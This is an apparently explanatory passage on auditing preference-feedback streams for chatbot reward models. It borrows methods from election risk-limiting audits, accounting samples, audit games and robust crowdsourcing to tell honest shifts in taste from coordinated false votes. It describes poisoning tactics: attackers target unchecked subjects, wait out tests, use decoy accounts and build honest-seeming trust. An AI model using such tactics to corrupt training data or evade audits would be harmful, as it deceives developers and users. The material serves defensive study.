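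The two causes are harder to separate when they affect the same questions. Suppose that honest preference for short code answers has risen from 50% to 80%, and that false votes make up 75% of the code comparisons, which brings the total to 95% (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80). A developer who tests only drift against corruption will declare drift about 60% of the time and corruption about 40%. Declaring drift lets the false votes in, while declaring corruption discards a real change. Adding the mixed hypothesis, that both causes are present, prevents this error but makes the test longer. If drift alone is true, each fresh judgement gives only 0.094 nats of evidence against the mixed hypothesis, so the developer needs about 49 judgements.

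A different kind of check may then be better. Suppose the developer can ask the owner of an account behind a code vote to prove that they are a real person with no other account, and that this check costs as much as three fresh judgements. Suppose honest users pass 80% of the time, because some ignore the request, and false accounts pass 5% of the time. The expected pass rate is then 80% under drift, 12.5% under corruption and 23.75% under the mixed hypothesis. The table shows the evidence for drift per unit of cost when drift is the true explanation, with one fresh judgement as the unit.

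| Rival to drift | Fresh judgement | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.495 | 0.397 |
| Mixed | 0.094 | 0.235 |

A fresh judgement is the better use of the budget when corruption is the only rival explanation. The mixed hypothesis is harder to rule out, so once it is included, the identity check becomes the best choice. About 7 identity checks then replace 49 fresh judgements and use only as much of the budget as 20.

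*Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) recommends dividing the average evidence by the average cost when a rule alternates between checks with different costs. Averaging each check's ratio of evidence to cost can mislead because it gives low-cost checks too much influence. In the paper's simulations, the rule using the recommended calculation cost up to 50% less than Chernoff's original rule and up to 90% less than the rule using averaged ratios.

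An AI judge could provide a still cheaper check. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test which of two values is the true share of items with some property, such as the share of programs that work. For each item, their method can use an AI verdict, a human verdict, or an AI verdict followed by a human check if enough doubt remains. In numerical experiments, it cost up to 39% less than the cheaper of human-only and AI-only testing. The developer must know how often the AI judge errs, or measure this on a pilot sample that humans have also judged. For preference feedback, that sample should be recent, and the judge should not have been trained on the suspect votes.

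### An attacker who knows the rule

Meeter and colleagues describe Chernoff's rule as a game. The experimenter chooses a check, an opponent called Nature chooses a rival hypothesis, and the KL divergence is the experimenter's gain. If the experimenter always makes the same check, Nature can choose a rival that this check never separates from the leading hypothesis. For example, a developer who checked only scripts could never tell drift from the mixed hypothesis. Nature is only a device for finding the worst case among the listed hypotheses. The truth in these models doesn't change in response to the checks, whereas an attacker can adapt to them.

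In the example stream, an attacker who learns that every check goes to code can target another subject. Hillel and colleagues changed a model's answers about a financial headline with 100 false votes. If an attacker placed 100 such votes among the 7,000 comparisons on other subjects, a developer who followed the rule would check none of them. If the developer instead used 20 of the 200 weekly checks on random comparisons outside code, the chance of drawing at least one false vote would be 25%, though a single judgement might not show that the vote was false.

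The attacker can also wait until the code-only test ends, usually after about ten checks. The result covers only the votes that the developer has sampled, so the test misses false votes that begin the following week. Cohen and Zhao's search has a similar weakness because it assumes that the abnormal process stays the same throughout. An attacker who knows that the most suspicious group receives every check could use a few obviously false accounts as decoys and vote more carefully with the rest. The developer should therefore keep part of the budget for unpredictable checks, as election auditors do when they draw ballots at random.

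## How election auditors and accountants choose what to check

A county that counts its ballots by machine has much the same problem as the developer. The machine may have made mistakes, or someone may have tampered with it, and officials don't have the resources to recount every ballot by hand. Many US states therefore use a risk-limiting audit, in which officials read randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported result or have counted them all. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) cites the Texas Secretary of State's office as saying that 16 states already use the method. Accountants have also long used samples to check a company's books, and they have to allow for some entries mattering far more than others.

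### What the risk limit guarantees

A risk-limiting audit starts from the assumption that the reported winner lost and looks for evidence against it. The lecture notes *Auditing Elections* define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome, where "outcome" means who won, not the exact totals. With a risk limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. The outcome of that count replaces the reported outcome, which the sample alone can confirm but not overturn.

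Under a 5% risk limit, the chance that a confirmed winner actually lost can be far below 5%. If one reported outcome in 1,000 is wrong and nearly all the correct ones pass the audit, at most about one confirmed outcome in 20,000 is wrong.

Lindeman, Stark and Yates stress in *BRAVO* that the guarantee holds regardless of why an outcome is wrong. An election auditor doesn't need to know whether a faulty scanner or a hacker is to blame, because a full hand count corrects the outcome either way. The developer does need to know the cause. The developer also can't recheck everything, because at 200 checks a week, judging one week's 10,000 comparisons again would take 50 weeks.

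### Polling the ballots

The simplest method, ballot polling, ignores the machine's data and applies Wald's sequential test to the paper. The statistician Philip Stark used it for the first time in a risk-limiting audit in Monterey County, California, after a small election for a water district. Of 2,111 ballots, the count gave 1,353 to Brenda Lewis, 742 to Thomas Mancini and 13 to write-in candidates. Stark, in *Report on Second Risk-Limiting Audit under AB 2023 in Monterey County, California*, describes the procedure:

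1. Set a running total T to 1.
2. Draw one of the 2,111 ballots at random and read it by hand. Ignore it if it has no valid vote.
3. For a vote for Lewis, multiply T by 0.6408/0.5 = 1.2816, where 64.08% is slightly less than her reported share. For any other vote, multiply T by 0.3592/0.5 = 0.7184.
4. Confirm Lewis as the winner if T is above 9.9, and count everything by hand if T is below 0.011. Otherwise draw another ballot.

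If Lewis really had only half the votes, the two multipliers would be equally likely. They average 1, so T would not tend to grow, and the chance of wrongly confirming her would be at most 10%.

Stark expected to need 58 ballots, but the audit took 92 draws because Mancini did surprisingly well in the early ones. The draws produced 56 votes for Lewis, 35 for Mancini and one ballot without a valid vote, which brought T to 10.16. Three ballots came up twice, so officials read 89 distinct ballots. The audit lasted about 90 minutes, but staff had first spent five person-hours stamping a serial number on each ballot so that they could draw at random.

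For a margin m, measured as a share of the valid votes, and a risk limit α, the expected number of ballots is roughly

n ≈ 2 × ln(1/α) / m².

The formula follows from the KL divergence. A winner with a margin of m has a share of (1 + m)/2, which diverges from an even split by about m²/2. With a margin of 10% and a risk limit of 5%, n is 2 × 2.996/0.01, or about 600 ballots. The number hardly depends on how many people voted, but it grows a hundredfold if the margin shrinks to 1%.

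The number of ballots a ballot polling audit must draw rises steeply as the margin of victory shrinks. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) calculates how many ballots each state would have had to draw in the 2016 presidential election for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. Under BRAVO, the standard polling method, Alabama would have needed 181 for its margin of 28.75% and Florida 96,608 for its margin of 1.24%. The paper's own method roughly halves these numbers but doesn't change how fast they grow as the margin shrinks.

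The multipliers in Monterey also depended on the reported share. If Lewis had really won with 55%, T would have tended to fall by about 1.2% per ballot, and the audit would probably have ended in an unnecessary full count. *ALPHA* (Stark, 2022) proposes a test that is updated using the ballots already read. The test also works with sampling without replacement and sampling by stratum, which BRAVO can't handle.

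### Comparing ballots with their records

Some voting machines keep a record of how they read each ballot. Auditors can then use ballot comparison, which the Berkeley course notes *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derive in detail. Officials first fix the full set of records, so that nobody can change them later, and confirm that they add up to the reported result. They then draw ballots at random and compare each with its own record. After n draws without a discrepancy, the strength of the remaining doubt is

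P = (1 − μ / (2γ))^n,

and the audit ends when P is no greater than the risk limit. Here μ is the margin divided by all ballots cast, including invalid ones, and γ is a number slightly above 1 that keeps one bad discrepancy from forcing a full count. Solving for n gives approximately

n ≈ 2γ × ln(1/α) / μ.

Misreading one ballot can change the margin by at most two votes, by turning a vote for the loser into a vote for the winner. To produce a false margin of 10%, the machine must therefore have misread at least 5% of the ballots. The chance that n draws miss all of these ballots is at most 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at n = 59. This calculation leaves out γ. With the notes' value of γ = 1.03905, auditors need 61 draws. They need 75 if they find one invalid ballot that the machine counted for the winner, and 128 if they find one vote for the loser that it counted for the winner.

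| Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 30 |
| 10% | 600 | 61 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 622 |

Comparison audits need far fewer ballots than polling audits because they check each sampled ballot against a record of how it was counted. If the count is accurate, nearly every check is a match, even when the vote is for the loser. In a polling audit, votes for the loser make the result harder to confirm. With a 10% margin, 45% of ballots are for the loser even if the count is perfect, so auditors have to read hundreds before they can distinguish a small lead from chance. In Monterey, Stark estimated that accurate records of individual ballots would have reduced the sample to roughly 30 ballots. He had tried to create such records from scanned images, but the software could not process about 10% of the images.

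Records for whole batches are far less useful, because auditors have to count every ballot in a batch to check its total. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, and calculates that ONEAudit, a method that checks single cards, would have needed about 1,300. Georgia was still auditing by batch in November 2026, when it hand-counted 600 batches with 1,050,204 ballots to check 20 contests, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). A developer who stores only weekly totals for each topic would have the same problem.

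### The record of a preference vote

For a preference vote, the equivalent record contains the question, both answers, their display order, the choice, the account and the time. Developers can easily store all of this, but they usually lack independent evidence of what the person chose, which a paper ballot provides in an election. The closest substitute is to ask the account holder.

In the example stream, the recorded votes on code split 95 to 5 in favor of short answers. At least 45% of those records would have to be reversed before short answers lost their lead. If six randomly chosen account holders all confirm their votes, the developer has met a 5% risk limit, because the chance of six confirmations with 45% of the records reversed is 0.55^6, or 2.8%. Six confirmations make it unlikely that someone has edited the stored votes or hijacked accounts on that scale, but they are no evidence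 against an attacker who created the accounts.

Elections have the same weakness, which auditors address separately. *Auditing Elections* calls for a compliance audit to check that the paper records include every valid vote exactly once and no others, and that nobody has tampered with them in storage. Without one, according to the notes, an audit "might simply confirm the incorrect outcome". The developer's equivalent is an identity check on each account.

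A fresh judgement by a trusted reviewer is more like polling, because the reviewer casts a new vote instead of rereading someone's ballot. The number of checks needed therefore grows as the margin shrinks. Confirming at a 5% risk limit that honest users prefer short code answers takes about six judgements if the split is 95 to 5, but about 600, or three weeks of the developer's budget, if it is 55 to 45.

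### Looking for a single bad item

Accountants use discovery sampling when one bad item, such as an invented invoice, would be reason enough for an investigation. If a share p of the items is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When 1% of items are bad, 299 random checks give a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and 200 give about 87%. A developer who used the whole weekly budget on random checks would probably draw at least one of Hillel and colleagues' 100 false votes.

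Drawing a false vote is only useful if the reviewer recognises it. If reviewers recognise 30% of the false votes they see, the share of checks that find one falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the chance of finding at least one in 200 checks falls to 45%. Even if reviewers recognise every false vote, 200 checks that find none let the developer be 95% confident only that fewer than 1.5% of the votes are false. There could still be about 149 false votes a week, more than Hillel and colleagues needed.

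*Auditing Elections* raises a more basic objection to older academic work on election audits, which asked how many ballots officials must check to find at least one error. Any large set of hand-marked ballots contains some that a machine misread, so finding one reveals little about who won. User votes also contain accidental clicks. Discovery sampling suits faults that should never occur, such as a stored vote that its account holder never cast, but it is a poor test for anything that honest users sometimes do.

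### Sampling by value

Suppose a company's ledger has one invoice for $900 and 100 invoices for $1 each. An auditor who picks one invoice at random has a less than 1% chance of checking the $900 invoice, which makes up 90% of the money. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor picks a random dollar and checks the invoice it belongs to, which raises that chance to 90%.

The large invoices are then over-represented in the sample, and the auditor has to correct for that. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, estimate what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. Let f be the misstated fraction of an item, π its share of the total value and q its chance of selection. In the simplest case, where each draw is from the full ledger, a checked item contributes

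f × π / q

to an average over all draws. This is inverse-probability weighting. An item that is twice as likely to come up counts half as much each time, so the expected result is the sum of f × π over the whole ledger for any choice of q, as long as no item that could be misstated has a selection chance of zero. If the auditor selects in proportion to value, q equals π and the estimate is the plain average of the misstated fractions.

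Shekhar and colleagues also let the auditor stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Their method keeps a running total like Stark's T for each possible value of the misstated fraction, and rules out a value when its total reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of error. It can choose entries using scores from an AI system that predicts which ones are wrong. Nobody knows in advance how accurate such a system will be on a new company's books, so the method measures how well the scores match the human findings and adjusts to ignore them if they don't. Poor scores make the audit take longer but don't invalidate the result.

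For preference feedback, the equivalent of a dollar is a unit of influence on the reward model. In one training step, a vote widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in proportion to

1 − σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)).

A vote's weight in a reward model's training update is 0.5 if the model scored the two answers equally, 0.05 if it already put the chosen answer 3 points ahead, and 0.95 if it had the chosen answer 3 points behind. The votes that contradict the model therefore move it the most. Over a full training run, a vote's effect also depends on how many other votes push the model in the opposite direction. The developer can measure the influence of a group of votes directly by retraining the model without them and comparing the scores.

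Suppose 9,900 votes in a week have an influence of 1 each and 100 votes on rarely discussed subjects have an influence of 20 each. The 100 votes have 2,000 of the 11,900 units, or 16.8%, so about 34 of 200 draws by influence fall on them, compared with 2 of 200 uniform draws. If reviewers could establish that 17 of those 34 were false and none of the other 166, the developer would get two different estimates:

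| Quantity | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all influence that comes from false votes | 17 / 200 | 8.5% |
| Share of all votes that are false | 17 × 0.0595 / 200 | 0.5% |

The weight of 0.0595 is a vote's share of the stream (1/10,000) divided by its chance of selection (20/11,900). The second estimate amounts to about 50 false votes, few enough to look harmless in a weekly total, but the first estimate puts those votes' share of the influence at 8.5%.

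Weighting makes the estimates right on average but can leave them imprecise. An ordinary vote has a weight of 1.19, so finding a single false one would raise the estimate by about 60 votes. The influence scores may also come from a model that false votes have already affected. A real change in taste begins with votes that contradict the old model, so this sampling will often select honest people whose preferences have changed, and being selected is not evidence that a vote is false.

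### Why the selection must be unpredictable

An auditor who needs complete certainty can check the entries from largest to smallest and stop when the rest are too small to matter. Shekhar and colleagues show that an auditor who accepts a small chance of error can stop much earlier by sampling at random. A fixed order also lets a dishonest opponent work out which entries nobody will check.

In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) model auditing as a game between an auditor and someone tempted to break the rules. The auditor might be a hospital looking for staff who open patients' records without a good reason. It can inspect only one of several targets and chooses the probability of inspecting each. The opponent learns these probabilities and then attacks the target with the greatest expected gain. Blocki and colleagues assume that the probabilities are public because a good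 security system should still work when the opponent knows its rules. The auditor only has to keep the outcome of each random draw secret until the opponent can no longer react to it.

A small invented game shows how to find the probabilities. Each week the developer can investigate either the code votes or the votes on rare subjects, and an investigation always exposes any false votes there. A successful attack is worth 6 to the attacker on code and 2 on rare subjects. An attacker who is caught loses accounts worth 2. The developer loses whatever the attacker gains.

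| Attacker's gain | Developer investigates code | Developer investigates rare subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on code | −2 | 6 |
| Attack on rare subjects | 2 | −2 |

If the developer always investigates code, the attacker gains 2 every week by attacking rare subjects. Tossing a fair coin is no better, because an attack on code then gains (−2 + 6)/2 = 2 on average. Let p be the probability of investigating code. Attacking code gains 6 − 8p on average, and attacking rare subjects gains 4p − 2. The developer does best by making these gains equal, which gives p = 2/3 and an average gain of 0.67 whichever target is attacked. If neither side can see the other's plan, the attacker's best mixture is to attack code one week in three. Rare subjects are less valuable to attack, but they receive two thirds of the attacks because the developer investigates them less often.

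Blocki and colleagues add a penalty that the auditor can choose. If the attacker loses 4 instead of 2 when caught, for example because the developer also deletes all earlier votes from the same accounts, the best value of p is 0.625 and the attacker loses 0.25 on average, so a rational attacker would give up. The model also includes the harm that penalties do, such as creating a climate of fear at the hospital. For a chatbot, that harm includes deleting honest users' votes by mistake.

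The solution depends on accurate payoff estimates. If an attack on rare subjects is actually worth 6, a developer who still investigates code two thirds of the time lets the attacker gain 3.33 a week, compared with 2 if the developer chose by flipping a fair coin. Extensions of the model cover other complications that matter for feedback. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for several inspectors who can each examine only some targets, as when one reviewer understands code and another finance. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) covers several opponents at once and guarantees the auditor's result even if they settle into the behaviour that is worst for the auditor.

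Election officials make their random draws in public. In Texas they rolled 20 ten-sided dice, and *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate* (Walker, 2026) describes Pennsylvania officials doing the same after the 2022 midterms. The resulting 20-digit number is the seed for a computer program that generates the list of ballots or batches to check. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) suggests letting observers roll some of the dice, so that nobody has to trust the officials' choice.

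Someone who knew the seed before the records were final could put every false record in a position the audit would not check. A developer should therefore close the week's log of votes, store a copy that no one can alter, and only then draw the seed. These steps also protect against an employee who edits stored votes.

### Where the comparison with ballots breaks down

A ballot has a correct reading, so a machine record that differs from it is wrong. But two honest people can disagree about which of two answers is better without either being mistaken, so a mismatch between a preference vote and a reviewer's judgement doesn't by itself prove that either is wrong.

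A developer who ignored this and used the ballot comparison formula would never finish an audit. The formula gives much more weight to errors that favoured the reported winner than to errors in the other direction. With γ at 1.03905, finding a vote for the loser that the machine gave to the winner adds 3.28 to the logarithm of P, while the opposite error subtracts only 0.67. Honest disagreements therefore don't cancel out in P, even if they do in the totals. With a 10% margin, P stops shrinking on average once about 4% of checks are mismatches, even if these are split evenly between the two directions, and honest people disagree about chatbot answers far more often than that.

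The developer has to compare rates of disagreement instead. Suppose reviewers disagree with 30% of confirmed users' votes on some kind of question, and would disagree with 50% of false votes. If a group's votes are false, the developer needs about 53 checks to establish this at odds of 100 to 1. The developer also has to check some confirmed users' votes to measure the 30%, and those votes must be on similar questions, because people disagree more about tone than about whether a program runs.

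In the example stream, the developer could close the log each Sunday, draw a random seed and divide the 200 checks into two parts. Thirty checks go to randomly chosen code comparisons, which reviewers recruited from confirmed users judge afresh. That is enough to tell 95% from 50%, even if the reviewers are fairly inconsistent. The other 170 are drawn from the whole stream in proportion to each vote's influence, with every vote having some chance of selection. If 100 votes on rare subjects have 20 times the usual influence, about 29 of these draws fall on them. Suppose reviewers disagree with 15 of those 29 votes, when the normal disagreement rate is 30%. The odds are then about 19 to 1 in favour of the 50% rate expected from false votes. This would justify more checks on those subjects the following week, but would be weak grounds for deleting anyone's votes.

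## Finding the honest raters when most may be colluding

In the example stream, an attacker who wants 95% of the code votes to favour short answers may need 180 of the 200 accounts. Honest raters then hold only 10% of the accounts, so trusting the majority would mean trusting the attacker. A weekly budget of 200 checks allows one check per account, which is not enough to judge any of them. It is better for the developer to sort the accounts into groups that vote alike and then check the groups.

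Agreement between raters is not a safe guide to honesty. In *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth*, Subramanian, Rosales and colleagues (2016) score each annotator by how well the other annotators' labels predict that person's own. The score identified simulated adversaries who reversed labels independently of one another. But colluding accounts agree with one another, so if they were the majority, such a score would make the honest raters look unreliable.

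### Why votes alone cannot settle it

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) studies how a manager can find the best items in a set, such as the top quarter, when n raters score items from 0 to 1. The manager corresponds to the trusted reviewer and judges a few items personally. An unknown fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that they make independent errors and broadly agree with the manager about which items are better. The others can collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

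If fewer than half of the raters are reliable, the ratings alone can't identify them. Suppose 200 raters have approved or rejected four answers at these rates:

| Raters | Approve A and B | Approve C and D |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 90% | 20% |
| Other 100 | 20% | 90% |

If A and B are the good answers, the first group is honest. But the table would look the same if C and D were good and the second group were honest. The attacker only has to copy the honest raters' behaviour with the answers swapped, treating C as honest raters treat A, and D as they treat B. Any given set of ratings then has the same probability in both situations. A method that uses only the ratings gives the same result in both, so it is wrong in one of them, and collecting more ratings doesn't help. If only 10% of raters are honest, the attacker can build nine false groups, each with its own swap, and the method has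 one chance in ten of picking the honest one.

The argument fails if the developer knows that more than half of the raters are reliable, because the larger group must then be the honest one. A developer who lets anyone open an account can't know that most raters are reliable. But the manager's own judgement of answer A is evidence for one group and against the other. A follow-up paper, *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016), gives an algorithm that reduces the untrusted data to a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate. Choosing among m candidates then takes only about log m verified data points.

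### Sorting raters into blocks

Because reliable raters broadly agree on the best items, they form one block of at least αn raters with similar top choices. At most 1/α separate blocks of that size can exist. If α is 0.3, 200 raters can contain at most three separate blocks of 60, so the manager has at most three groups to judge instead of 200 individual raters.

The blocks are hard to find because few raters have judged the same items. If each rater scores 50 random items out of 10,000, two raters have an average of 0.25 items in common. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues therefore works on everyone's ratings at once:

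1. Assign items to raters at random and collect the ratings.
2. Fill in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, marking in each row the fraction β of items that the rater seems to like best. The table has to fit the observed ratings while using few distinct patterns of rows.
3. When all the ratings are in, have the manager rate a random sample of items.
4. Score each row by the manager's ratings of the items marked in it, and keep the αn rows with the highest scores.
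5. Average those rows and turn the average into a single list of items.

The second step is a form of low-rank matrix completion. If all reliable raters had the same favourites, their rows would be identical, and that part of the table would have rank 1. The algorithm limits the table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, because this is much easier to compute with than the rank. The limit must be loose enough to allow 1/α blocks, since a false block can look as coherent as the honest one, and only the manager's ratings can show which to discard.

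Marking the same number of items in every row blocks another attack. Without this rule, when few items are good, a spammer who rates half the items highly would have far more influence than an honest rater who approves only a tenth. The manager rates last so that attackers can no longer react. A developer should close the week's log before drawing a random sample for the same reason.

### What the guarantee costs

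Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with 99% probability, the average quality of the chosen items is within ε of the best possible. The manager needs on the order of 1/(βε²) checks, and each rater must supply on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings. The table applies these formulas to a search for the best quarter of items (β = 0.25), leaving out constants and logarithms and assuming as many items as raters.

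| Reliable share α | Permitted error ε | Manager's checks | Ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.2 | 100 | 39,063 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 400 | 625,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 100 | 2,500,000 |

The manager's work doesn't grow with n because the raters do the sorting. Two million raters can't be divided into more blocks of 30% than 200 raters can, and a random sample of a given size measures a long list's quality about as accurately as a short list's. In the proof, the manager's sample has to be accurate for every possible group of αn rows. This requirement introduces a factor of log(n/αn), which simplifies to log(1/α) because n cancels. With all the terms inside the logarithm included, reducing the reliable share from 40% to 10% raises this factor only from 3.9 to 5.3. When α is no larger than β, no method can succeed with substantially fewer than 1/(βε²) checks.

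The omitted constants are large. Steinhardt and colleagues give explicit ones for the step that selects the best rows, and these raise the number of checks in the table's first case from 100 to about 119,000. The constants come from a worst-case proof and are probably far larger than needed in practice, but the figure of 100 still shows only how the work scales.

The number of ratings required is even less realistic, since 39,063 ratings take 15 years at 50 votes a week. The number also rises with the ratio of items to raters, which is 50 in the example stream, and rises further if raters are noisy. If reliable raters match a yes-or-no judgement by the manager only 60% of the time, the guaranteed error becomes 6ε. Keeping the total error at 0.2 then takes 36 times as many checks and 1,296 times as many ratings. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) still describes the most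 efficient way to combine a few trusted points with a large untrusted set as an open question.

The guarantee is therefore useless for a stream of 200 accounts, though the method may still find blocks much clearer than the worst case. The developer would also have to change how it collects votes, because normally only one person votes on each chatbot comparison. It could have many accounts judge the same comparisons, or treat kinds of answer, such as short answers about code, as the items.

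### Checking where the blocks disagree

The manager in this method checks random items, including many on which all the blocks agree, and checking those can't show which block is honest. If the developer instead picks comparisons on which two blocks disagree, and reviewers side with the honest block 80% of the time, about seven checks give odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. Steinhardt and colleagues leave open whether choosing queries based on earlier ratings would reduce the work.

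*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) uses disagreement in this way for questions that have a right answer. Suppose 80% of workers are adversarial and the others err 1% of the time. We can then expect at most 80.2% of workers to give the same wrong answer, so a larger majority must be right. When the majority is smaller, a trusted expert answers the question and the method removes the workers who got it wrong, at least 19.8% of the total. The attackers have to answer correctly or lose accounts, and the number of expert answers doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

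This method works for questions of fact but not for questions of taste. If 10% of the accounts in the example stream are honest, and honest raters almost never err, a false majority can't exceed about 90%. The 95% majority for short code answers is above that limit, so the method would accept it without a check. But the honest programmers were evenly split, and the majority reached 95% because half of them voted with the attacker.

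### Learning whom to reverse

A rater who always picks the worse answer is as informative as one who always picks the better, provided the developer knows which is which. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value tₖ between −1 and 1 and model the probability that this rater prefers a to b as

σ(tₖ × (R(a) − R(b))),

where R is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together. Votes count normally when trust is near 1, hardly at all when it is near 0, and in reverse when it is near −1. The raters don't have to judge the same comparisons, because one reward model learns from all of them, so the method suits chatbot votes better than the block method does.

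The model has a sign ambiguity. If every score and every trust value changes sign, each product stays the same and so does the probability of every vote. The votes therefore fit the correct ranking and its reverse equally well. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting all scores at zero and all trust values equal. The first update is then a plain count of votes, so the larger of the reliable and adversarial groups sets the direction. Later updates raise the trust of raters who agree with that direction and reduce or reverse everyone else's. The method therefore depends on reliable raters outnumbering adversarial ones. The table shows how often it found the correct direction in 200 simulated runs.

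| Four raters | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, adversarial and random raters in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method was right in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and learned the reverse when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters made little difference except when the numbers of reliable and adversarial raters were close.

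With three reliable raters and one adversary who opposed them less consistently, the method still found the correct direction in every run, and the adversary's trust value was negative but closer to zero. An adversary who reversed half of the votes at random ended with trust near zero, and one who reversed a quarter ended slightly above zero.

Simulated robots trained on such feedback also did well. In a task of sweeping an object into a hole, with one adversary among four raters, the method reached about 85% success, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The method extends PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally and had a success rate near zero. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 with two reliable raters, two random ones and one adversary. Replacing the adversary with a third random rater lowered the score to 263, since random votes contain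 no information to recover.

The benefit is smaller in human data when there is no attack. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a model without trust values. The dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold items, which may explain the small gain. Shejole and colleagues also added artificial spammers and adversaries, up to 44.4% of all workers and so never a majority. Models with signed trust values held up best, while those that ignored reliability lost much of their accuracy.

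Trusted checks could replace the assumption that most raters are reliable. The correct scores and their reverse predict opposite answers to every comparison, so if reviewers agree with the correct scores 80% of the time, about seven fresh judgements again give odds of 100 to 1. If the reviewers favour the reverse, the developer flips the sign of every score. Hosseini and colleagues leave such external checks to future work.

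However, real attackers don't have to vote falsely every time. An account that votes honestly on every subject except one earns positive trust, and its false votes on that subject then count in full. Disagreement among honest people also makes the attack easier. Suppose raters differ only about length, with 80 honest accounts preferring long answers, 80 honest accounts preferring short ones, and 40 false accounts, a fifth of the total, voting for short. Short answers win by 120 accounts to 80, and the model counts the votes of the 80 honest people who prefer long answers in reverse.

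### When honest raters change at different times

Suppose there is no attacker, but 80 of the 200 account holders now prefer short code answers and the other 120 still prefer long ones. With α at 0.4, the block method finds two blocks, both honest. The manager's checks then pick the block that shares the manager's taste. Reviewers trained under last year's guidelines would choose the 120 after about seven checks, and reviewers whose own taste had changed would choose the 80 just as quickly. The odds of 100 to 1 concern which block agrees with the reviewers. The model of Steinhardt and colleagues treats honest people who disagree with the manager the same as attackers.

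Choosing the manager's block is right when the answer doesn't depend on taste, as when the question is whether a program runs. It is also right when the reviewers represent the people the chatbot is meant to serve and the other block is false. But it suppresses a real change in taste when the reviewers have kept the old taste or come from only one group of users.

*A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) uses this dependence on the reviewers deliberately. In its example, a market researcher wants to know what students like, but the survey didn't record who was a student. The researcher hires a few students to judge some random products and uses their answers to extract the student preferences from the whole survey. If each customer has rated ten products without error, this can work even when students are little more than one in 1,024 of the customers, though the number of customers must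 exceed the number of products raised to the tenth power. The people who supply the trusted answers can therefore determine whose preferences are recovered, even when they represent a tiny minority.

Learned trust can reverse the votes of the people who changed, which is worse than ignoring them. If raters differ only in whether they prefer long or short answers, the 80 get negative trust, and the model counts their votes for short answers as votes for long ones. An ordinary reward model would score long answers 0.41 higher at a split of 120 to 80, score both equally at 100 to 100, and then gradually come to favour short ones. A model with signed trust would keep favouring long answers until about half of the users had changed, then suddenly switch to short ones. The switch could come even later if the developer continues training an old model, because training tended to preserve the direction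 of large starting scores in the tests by Hosseini and colleagues.

In practice, raters differ about much more than length. If the 80 still agree with everyone else about accuracy and tone, a single trust value for all subjects stays positive and their code votes count. An attacker who lies only about code would keep a positive value for the same reason. Separate trust values for each subject would expose that attacker but could also reverse the votes of honest people whose preferences changed first. If an account's history covers equal periods before and after the rater's preferences changed, half of the votes contradict the other half, and the account's trust on that subject falls towards zero, as it did for the intermittent adversary. A one-week window avoids mixing the two periods but leaves only about 15 code votes per account.

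Ordinary spam filters also tend to remove honest minorities. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three kinds of filter on subjective tasks and found that most spammers' labels resembled those of good annotators. Under most methods, removing more people reduced the variety of opinions without removing spam more accurately. One alternative is to estimate separate answers for different groups, as *NUTMEG* (2025) does. In simulations, it recovered most of the true labels for a minority with a quarter as much data as the majority, but accuracy for that minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%. Awerbuch and Kleinberg's *Competitive Collaborative Learning* allows the best choice to differ between coalitions of honest users with different tastes, and allows quality to change over time. In this model, each honest user soon does nearly as well on average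 as the best available choice would allow, even with dishonest users present.

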